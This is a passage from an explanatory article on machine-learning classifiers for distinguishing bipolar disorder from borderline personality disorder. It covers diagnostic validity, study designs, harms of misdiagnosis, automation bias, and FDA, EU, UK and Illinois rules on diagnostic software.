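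Nassir Ghaemi and Mark Ruffalo reject this argument in *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) and compare an invalid manual to a dictionary with false definitions. They write that research criteria from the 1970s contained 14 valid diagnoses, and that the DSM's third edition added 278 invalid ones, for a total of 292. But a diagnosis that nobody has validated may still turn out to be valid. A drug trial can also show that people who meet certain criteria benefit from the drug, even if the criteria divide a continuous range.

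A classifier that predicts a diagnosis may not be as useful as the diagnosis itself. The version of the 2021 Sydney classifier that used full questionnaire scores classified 91 people as having bipolar disorder. Of these, 69 had that diagnosis and 22 (24%) had been diagnosed by the interviewers with borderline personality disorder. Results from drug trials in patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with bipolar disorder would need adjustment before being applied to this mixed group. The Oxford researchers could drop the word "distinct" and argue only that their method is useful, but they would then need data on prognosis or treatment, which they did not collect.

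### Predicting something other than a category

Van Oosterzee proposes that classifiers predict the course of an illness, or which treatment will help, instead of a DSM diagnosis. Hospital admission within a year, for example, does not depend on how the DSM defines borderline personality disorder. The proposal's weakness so far is that models of remission have often done only slightly better than chance on new patients.

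Some researchers would replace diagnostic categories with dimensions. ICD-11 already grades personality disorder by severity, though it keeps bipolar disorder as a category. HiTOP (the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology) groups symptoms and traits into broad spectra, and places borderline features partly with depression and anxiety and partly with antagonism towards others. RDoC (Research Domain Criteria), a framework from the US National Institute of Mental Health, starts from functions such as the response to threat or reward, which researchers can study across diagnoses. *Machine learning for precision psychiatry* (2017) argues that learning algorithms suit this work because they can look for hidden structure in data on behaviour, brains and genes.

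These approaches do not solve the problem of labels. A program that predicts a severity rating is trained to reproduce the rater's judgment. Many clustering algorithms divide patients into as many groups as the researcher requests, even if the data vary continuously and contain no distinct groups. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) recommends dimensional measures but also stresses the need to check that a measure captures what it is supposed to. Clinicians would still have to decide which scores warrant treatment.

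The Oxford study fits a dimensional view at least as well as a categorical one. Perez Arribas and colleagues plotted people on a "triangular spectrum", where someone could lie anywhere between bipolar and borderline. But the corners of the triangle came from the original diagnoses, so the plot could not show whether other corners would describe the patients better.

The American Psychiatric Association proposed a partial move in this direction in January 2026. Under its plan, an assessment would have four parts: the person's circumstances and functioning, biological factors, a diagnosis that can be more or less specific, and symptoms that occur across many conditions. It also suggested renaming its manual the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*. WBHM (2026) reported that the manual would become an online "living document" and that there was no strict timetable. The committee was still presenting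 work in progress in May, according to Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026).

Ghaemi and Ruffalo complain that the plan reorganises the manual without addressing which diagnoses are real. Ruffalo would rank diagnoses by the strength of their evidence, and Ghaemi would start again with new research criteria. After any of these changes, today's classifiers would be predicting diagnoses from an older system.

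### The dispute over borderline itself

Some critics want to abolish the borderline diagnosis. According to an analysis described by Sears (2026) in *Is It Time to Abolish Borderline Personality Disorder as a Diagnosis?*, the label can increase stigma and discredit what patients know from experience. It can also lead clinicians to treat neurodivergence, gender diversity or culturally different ways of showing emotion as symptoms. When a patient complains angrily about poor care, for example, staff may record the anger as part of the disorder.

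Defenders of the diagnosis can reply that it gives people access to psychotherapies designed for it, and that a new name might soon attract the same stigma. Both sides can accept that the distress is real, but they disagree about whether "personality disorder" is the right description of it.

The Oxford results cannot establish whether borderline personality disorder is a valid diagnosis, because a classifier can learn to predict even a misconceived category if clinicians apply it consistently. Of the 31 people in the Oxford borderline group, 29 were women, which could reflect who has the disorder, who seeks help or whom clinicians tend to label. Mood ratings show that the group had less stable moods than the volunteers, but a critic could accept this and still reject the diagnosis.

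### Evidence that does not depend on the label

All five studies in Dargél and colleagues' review were cross-sectional and used people who already had a diagnosis. A stronger study would recruit everyone referred to a clinic with unstable moods, before diagnosis. Researchers would record the classifier's prediction but hide it from the clinicians, then follow the patients for several years to check whether the diagnoses were right.

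The most informative patients would be those whose classifier label differs from their clinical diagnosis. Suppose clinicians and the classifier label the same 200 patients borderline, and ten of them (5%) have a manic episode within five years. Clinicians label another 40 borderline but the classifier labels them bipolar, and 16 of these (40%) have a manic episode in that time. The classifier would then have detected something that the clinicians missed. The assessors at follow-up must not know the classifier's labels, and the researchers would have to allow for treatment, since a drug may prevent the manic episode that would have revealed bipolar disorder.

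Response to lithium is another outcome that the DSM criteria do not define. In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly give lithium or a placebo to patients whose diagnosis is uncertain:

| Classifier's answer | Improved on lithium | Improved on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | 55% | 30% | 25 points |
| Borderline | 35% | 30% | 5 points |

The placebo group is necessary because some people improve without the drug. Here lithium helps mainly the patients classified as bipolar. If this were also true among patients with the same clinical diagnosis, the classifier would add information to the clinician's judgement. The trial would still not prove that these patients have bipolar disorder, because lithium doesn't help some patients who have it and may help people with other conditions.

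Researchers could also test whether using the classifier helps patients. They would randomly assign clinics to use it or to work as usual, then compare patients' hospital stays, side effects and quality of life a year or two later. Agreement between the classifier and the final diagnosis would be a poor measure of success, because clinicians who see its output may adopt it. Better results for patients would justify using the classifier even if the dispute about the diagnostic categories continued.

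### When the patient disagrees

*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) criticises projects that match questionnaire scores to loosely related data, such as the colours in someone's photographs, and then claim the diagnostic value of a trained clinician. The paper calls this "conceptual overfitting" because it reduces a complicated condition to surface correlations. If a program infers a disorder in this way from someone's phone or posts, that person has good grounds to object that the program measured something other than the disorder.

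Patients can also challenge the facts or how they are interpreted. They may know that they worked night shifts in the month when the phone recorded little sleep, that someone else was using the device, or that a burst of spending paid for a planned house move. A patient is often the only witness to how long a mood lasted and what set it off. The Oxford classifier relied entirely on patients' own ratings, so it would be inconsistent to trust those ratings and ignore patients' explanations of them.

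Patients can also be wrong about their diagnosis. People in a manic episode often do not recognise that they are ill, and embarrassment or fear of medication can lead someone to reject a correct diagnosis. A patient's disagreement with the classifier is therefore a reason to reassess the diagnosis using evidence that was not given to the classifier, such as dated records or a relative's account, rather than to run the same program again.

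A clinician should avoid counting a patient's objection to the classifier's result as a symptom. Anger and an uncertain sense of self are criteria for borderline personality disorder, so a clinician who already believes the classifier could read an angry denial as confirmation. If agreeing and objecting both count in favour of the diagnosis, nothing the patient says can correct it. Until someone has done a full assessment, the record should describe the result as a program's inference and include its date, the data behind it and the patient's reasons for disputing it.

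## What happens when a classifier's output is used as a diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis harms patients mostly through the treatment that follows. A classifier's output can cause the same harm once a clinician or patient treats it as a diagnosis, even if the developers meant it only as a reason for further assessment.

### Borderline treated as bipolar disorder

Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a 24-year-old woman with borderline personality disorder as bipolar, and her doctor prescribes lithium. She will need regular blood tests, because an effective dose is close to a toxic one, and years of use can damage the kidneys and thyroid. An overdose can be fatal, which is a serious risk in a disorder whose criteria include repeated suicidal acts. Among the other common drugs for bipolar disorder, valproate can cause severe birth defects and quetiapine often leads to weight gain.

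A woman with borderline personality disorder who is misdiagnosed with bipolar disorder because of a classifier's output may benefit little from a mood stabiliser. In a British trial with 276 borderline patients, Crawford, Sanatinia and colleagues (2018) found that the mood stabiliser lamotrigine worked no better than a placebo over a year. She may also miss out on psychotherapy, the main treatment for borderline personality disorder. If her moods keep changing, her doctor may conclude that she has treatment-resistant bipolar disorder and add a second drug.

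### Bipolar disorder treated as borderline

The opposite mistake, diagnosing bipolar disorder as borderline personality disorder, can leave a patient without preventive medication. The best figures on how often this happens come from people whose doctors had diagnosed depression instead. *A machine learning algorithm to differentiate bipolar disorder from major depressive disorder* (Tomasik, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with people in the UK who had depressive symptoms. The interviews found bipolar disorder in 126 people with a recent diagnosis of depression, which they had had for 2.7 years on average. Of these 126 people, 94% had taken antidepressants, and 94% had never taken a mood stabiliser.

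The borderline label can also change how staff see a patient. Lewis and Appleby (1988), in *Personality Disorder*, gave psychiatrists written cases, some of which mentioned an earlier diagnosis of personality disorder. The psychiatrists judged the patients in those cases more difficult and less deserving of care. The experiment is old and did not single out borderline personality disorder, but it suggests that an unchecked label in the notes can affect a patient's care.

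### Errors and delays in present practice

Patients already face long delays in diagnosis. De Azevedo Cardoso and colleagues cite a systematic review in which the median delay to a bipolar diagnosis was 6.7 years. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because many patients have depressive episodes first.

The same editorial cites a study in which 76.8% of people with bipolar disorder had been misdiagnosed, mostly with depression. It also describes a classifier that predicted whose reported mood diagnosis would differ from the result of an interview. Of 1,045 variables, the strongest predictors were severe depressive symptoms and an unstable self-image. An unstable self-image is also a criterion for borderline personality disorder, so the people who most need a second opinion may also be the hardest to classify.

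A fair test compares a classifier with ordinary care rather than with perfect diagnosis. Nicholas Jacobson, a Dartmouth researcher who develops a therapy chatbot, made a similar argument at a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meeting in November 2025. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), he compared such systems to self-driving cars, which are measured against human performance.

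A comparison of classifiers with psychiatrists must also account for scale. A psychiatrist who mistakes anger for mania misdiagnoses some of her own patients, and a colleague may catch the error, but a classifier with the same fault repeats it in every clinic that uses it.

### How one error spreads

People tend to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems (automation bias). In a webinar on its *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the FDA said this can lead a clinician either to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because the program gave no prompt. For example, a clinician who sees "borderline: 0.85" may not ask about past hypomania.

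Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, with and without a program's recommendations. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' agreement with an expert panel. Wrong recommendations accompanied by a brief, easily understood explanation made the clinicians' choices worse. The experiment concerned treatment rather than diagnosis, but it gives reason not to assume that an explanation will help clinicians spot a program's mistakes.

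Clinicians' deference to a program also affects the records used to judge it. Suppose 1,000 patients have borderline personality disorder. Working alone, clinicians diagnose 850 correctly and record the other 150 as bipolar. A program classifies 800 correctly and the other 200 as bipolar, including 50 of the patients the clinicians got wrong. The clinicians and the program therefore disagree about 250 patients. The program is wrong about 150 of them and the clinicians about 100.

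If the clinicians now give way in 40% of these disagreements, they adopt 60 of the program's errors and correct 40 of their own:

| Out of 1,000 patients | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses in the records | 850 | 830 |
| Records that agree with the program | 750 | 850 |
| Correct answers from the program | 800 | 800 |

The records have become slightly less accurate, but if a hospital checked the program against them, the program's measured accuracy would rise from 75% to 85%. A new classifier trained on these records would also learn some of the old program's mistakes.

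Later clinicians may find it hard to trace the error, because the record may list only "bipolar disorder" without noting that the diagnosis came from a classifier. The patient then tells the next clinic that she has bipolar disorder, and her lithium prescription seems to confirm it, even though the record, her account and the prescription all stem from the same classifier output. Hospitals could limit the problem by recording where each diagnosis came from and by having clinicians assess some patients without seeing the classifier's output. Only those independent assessments should be used as labels for testing the classifier.

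### What the FDA has authorised

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) lists the conditions for which the agency has authorised digital mental health devices. The list includes depression, anxiety, insomnia, substance use disorders and autism, but not bipolar disorder or borderline personality disorder.

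A 2026 review by Albitar and colleagues found 16 authorised products that clinicians prescribe or direct. Only four support diagnosis, all for autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Gupta (2025) explains in *FDA Perspective* that the authorised autism aids indicate to clinicians whether a child may have autism, and that the ADHD tests measure attention and impulsivity without making a diagnosis.

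The executive summary states that none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA is for mental health. The minutes of the November meeting state only that none uses generative AI for mental health. This narrower claim is safer because Canvas Dx, one of the autism aids, uses machine learning.

### What the advisory committee said

The committee discussed devices that use generative AI on 6 November 2025 and considered a series of hypothetical products. The first was a chatbot that a doctor prescribes to treat an adult's depression. The committee saw possible benefits, such as shorter waits for care, but also a risk that the chatbot would miss signs of self-harm or give unsafe advice.

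Members considered the risk substantially greater for an over-the-counter version that would diagnose and treat depression without a clinician. According to the FDA minutes, they agreed that diagnosis requires ruling out other medical and psychiatric conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and that current AI systems cannot do these things reliably. They rated a product that would diagnose several conditions "related to sadness" as the riskiest. People with bipolar or borderline personality disorder could easily be among its users, since both groups often seek help when depressed.

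For autonomous diagnosis, the committee wanted:

- close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses
- proven ways to rule out other conditions
- extensive data from randomised trials
- a way to stop or call in a clinician when the answer is uncertain or the risk is high

Agreement with clinicians would not be enough on its own, since a program can copy their mistakes. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee also wanted independent investigators to run long trials.

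Speakers disagreed about who should be responsible for a harmful mistake. Jacobson thought the developer should be mainly responsible if the tool directly causes the harm. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said liability usually falls on those who deploy a tool. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen warned that companies might use FDA authorisation as a defence against patients' claims. The FDA does not have to follow the committee's advice.

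### Where the 2026 guidance draws the line

Some software that helps clinicians make decisions is not a medical device under US law. The guidance that the FDA (2026) issued in January explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical tests or sensors.
2. It uses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or published studies.
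3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the program.

The guidance does not discuss classifiers for bipolar disorder or borderline personality disorder, but its examples suggest how the conditions would apply to them:

| Software for clinicians | Likely status |
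|---|---|
| Diagnoses bipolar disorder from a voice recording | Device, because it analyses a signal |
| Diagnoses borderline from a brain scan or EEG | Device, because it analyses an image or signal |
| Diagnoses either disorder from a month of continuous movement data | Device, because it analyses a pattern |
| Gives only the answer "borderline" from a questionnaire | Probably a device, because it gives one specific diagnosis |
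| Gives a list of possible diagnoses, with reasons and evidence that the clinician can check | Possibly not a device |

The FDA classes software as a device if it diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences, and a program that diagnosed bipolar disorder from speech would work in much the same way. Daily mood ratings are harder to categorize, because they are symptoms reported by the patient but also repeated measurements.

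The new guidance makes an exception to the third condition. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single answer if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a program that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A classifier that chooses between bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder would rarely qualify, because clinicians would mainly use it when both diagnoses are plausible.

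The FDA also deleted language that had denied the exemption to software that produces a risk score or probability, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*. A score of 0.70 may therefore be easier to offer without FDA review, although such a score can be badly wrong in a clinic with a different mix of patients. The exemption's fourth condition still applies. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 mammography cases remains a device partly because clinicians cannot see which variables influenced its recommendations. A classifier based on 57 signature terms would have similar difficulty meeting the condition.

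The exemption covers only software for professionals. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not address decision support for patients. However, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page says that the agency's existing policies still apply to patient-facing software that meets the definition of a device.

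A separate FDA guidance covers low-risk wellness products. According to the examples quoted in Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance*, a product may claim to help people relax or manage stress, but a claim to treat an anxiety disorder or diagnose autism brings it under device regulation. By the same logic, an app that invites users to "track your mood" could be called a wellness product, but not if its maker claims that it detects bipolar disorder.

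The largest gap concerns general-purpose chatbots. Their makers do not usually sell them as diagnostic devices, and the committee's chair said that the November meeting would not focus on them. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* that patients may mistake a chatbot's output for professional advice and be unable to judge its accuracy.

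### Europe, Britain and US states

European Union rules also depend on the maker's intended purpose. Under EU medical device law, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs review by an independent body before sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight by people who are aware of automation bias. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since that month postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

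In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency treats software intended for diagnosis as a medical device. In its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, the agency asks makers to define what the product is for, who will use it and on whom. A company cannot avoid the rules with a disclaimer if the rest of its marketing presents the product as a diagnostic test.

Several US states, including Illinois, have also begun to regulate the use of AI in therapy (Covington, *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices*, 2025). The Illinois law of August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, which it defines to include diagnosing mental health conditions. These professionals may use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or use it to detect clients' emotions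 or mental states. An Illinois therapist who ran a mood classifier on session recordings could therefore be breaking the law even if the FDA had no objection.

### Claims by developers and companies

The algorithm that Tomasik's group developed is among the better-tested tools with a commercial connection. Some of the researchers worked for Psyomics, a company in Cambridge. The group concluded that the algorithm "accurately identified patients with [bipolar disorder] in various clinical scenarios".

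The main evidence is that a classifier achieved an AUC of 0.92 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.97) in distinguishing 126 people with unrecognised bipolar disorder from 187 with depression. It used answers to an online questionnaire, averaging 284 questions, and proteins from dried blood spots. The researchers kept tuning separate from testing, which avoids a common source of inflated scores. The classifier also did well on people with no earlier mood diagnosis, distinguishing bipolar disorder from depression with an AUC of 0.89.

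These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion:

- All the participants came from the same online study, so the researchers did not test the algorithm in a separate clinic.
- The strongest predictors were symptoms of mania, such as elevated mood and talkativeness. The telephone interview that supplied the labels asked about the same symptoms about two weeks later.
- The researchers left out people who answered a question about elevated mood differently online and by telephone. They also ran an analysis that included these people, but the 0.92 excludes them.
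- The interview covered only mania and depression, so it could not identify borderline personality disorder.

A patient with borderline personality disorder who reports elevated mood and risky behaviour might score high for bipolar disorder, and the study could not have detected the mistake. The study provides good evidence that a long questionnaire can predict the result of an interview about mania, but no evidence that the algorithm can distinguish between the two disorders.

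Voice analysis companies make broader claims. At the FDA meeting, Grace Chang, chief executive of Kintsugi, presented a tool that screens for depression and anxiety. When asked how objective measures could separate conditions with similar symptoms, she said that acoustic markers capture physiological differences between the conditions, and that blinded trials test the markers against structured interviews. Such trials may support the screening claim, but they do not show that voice can distinguish bipolar disorder from related conditions. In the phone-call studies by Faurholt-Jepsen's group, the AUC for bipolar disorder against depression was only 0.58.

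MedLink Global is developing Comentra, a system that suggests diagnoses and treatments. In *AI as a Task-Replacing Tool for Psychiatric Care*, Correll (2026) describes a sensible safeguard that requires the system to request missing information, such as whether the patient has ever been manic, before recommending anything. Correll, a psychiatrist and the company's chief medical officer, says that in data on about 40,000 patients, patients tended to have better outcomes when their clinicians had already made the choices the system now suggests.

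That comparison cannot show that the system would improve care, because clinicians may find it easier to make the recommended choice for patients with simpler problems, who would do better anyway. Correll says the company is "cleared to sell" the system but still has to show that it is better than usual care.

Few products have much published evidence. Correll's article cites a 2025 review of 84 AI products that support clinical decisions in mental health. Only seven had regulatory clearance in the United States, the European Union or the UK, and the reviewers found five peer-reviewed validation studies for those seven.

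### What evidence each use would need

The evidence a classifier needs depends on what people do with its output. Gupta makes this point for diagnostic devices in general, and it separates five possible uses here:

| Use | Main danger | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening people who have not sought help | Many false alarms | Accuracy in that population, and enough clinicians to assess those flagged |
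| Prompting a fuller assessment | False reassurance when there is no prompt | More correct diagnoses, or earlier ones, than ordinary care or a short checklist |
| Second opinion | Clinicians abandon a correct diagnosis | Clinicians who see the output make better decisions than those who do not |
| Monitoring after diagnosis | Missed episodes or needless alarm | Reliable detection of changes within each person, and better outcomes when clinicians respond |
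| Stand-alone diagnosis | Wrong treatment with nobody to catch the error | Tests on all likely conditions in several places, then trials of patients' outcomes |

The case for using a classifier is strongest at present when its output prompts a fuller assessment, because a false alarm may lead only to a longer interview. This use also addresses a known failure. General practitioners had made 81% of the earlier depression diagnoses in Tomasik and colleagues' main sample, and a prompt could remind them to ask about past mania. A classifier may not be necessary for this. Symptoms of mania were the strongest predictors in that study's classifier, so a trial should test whether it does better than a few direct questions about them.

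Screening is harder to justify because most people flagged would not have the disorder. De Azevedo Cardoso and colleagues describe a birth cohort in which information collected at age 18 predicted a bipolar diagnosis at 22 with a balanced accuracy of 75%. The strongest predictors included suicide risk, anxiety, physical abuse by a parent and money problems. These are good reasons to offer a young person help, but they are not specific to bipolar disorder.

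To test a classifier as a second opinion, researchers should have clinicians record a diagnosis before they see its output. They can then count how often clinicians change a wrong diagnosis to a correct one after seeing the output, and how often they do the reverse. If clinicians correct ten diagnoses but get ten others wrong that they first had right, the classifier has not improved accuracy, even if they find it helpful.

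Monitoring does not require choosing between the two disorders, but better detection does not necessarily improve patients' health. De Azevedo Cardoso and colleagues compare two meta-analyses of smartphone-based programs for bipolar disorder. One found that the programs reduced manic and depressive symptoms, while the other, which had stricter inclusion criteria, found no significant benefit. In a trial of an app-based therapy, prompts that focused on awareness made symptoms worse. Patients may also object to what an app collects, since people are generally less comfortable sharing their location and communication logs than their health data.

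A classifier that makes diagnoses on its own needs the most evidence, because no clinician is there to notice when a patient has both disorders or neither. Its developers would have to test it on people with depression, ADHD, post-traumatic stress and drug-induced symptoms, as well as on people with bipolar or borderline personality disorder. They would also have to show that it can withhold an answer when a patient's history is incomplete, and that waiting for a clinician does not then harm the patient.
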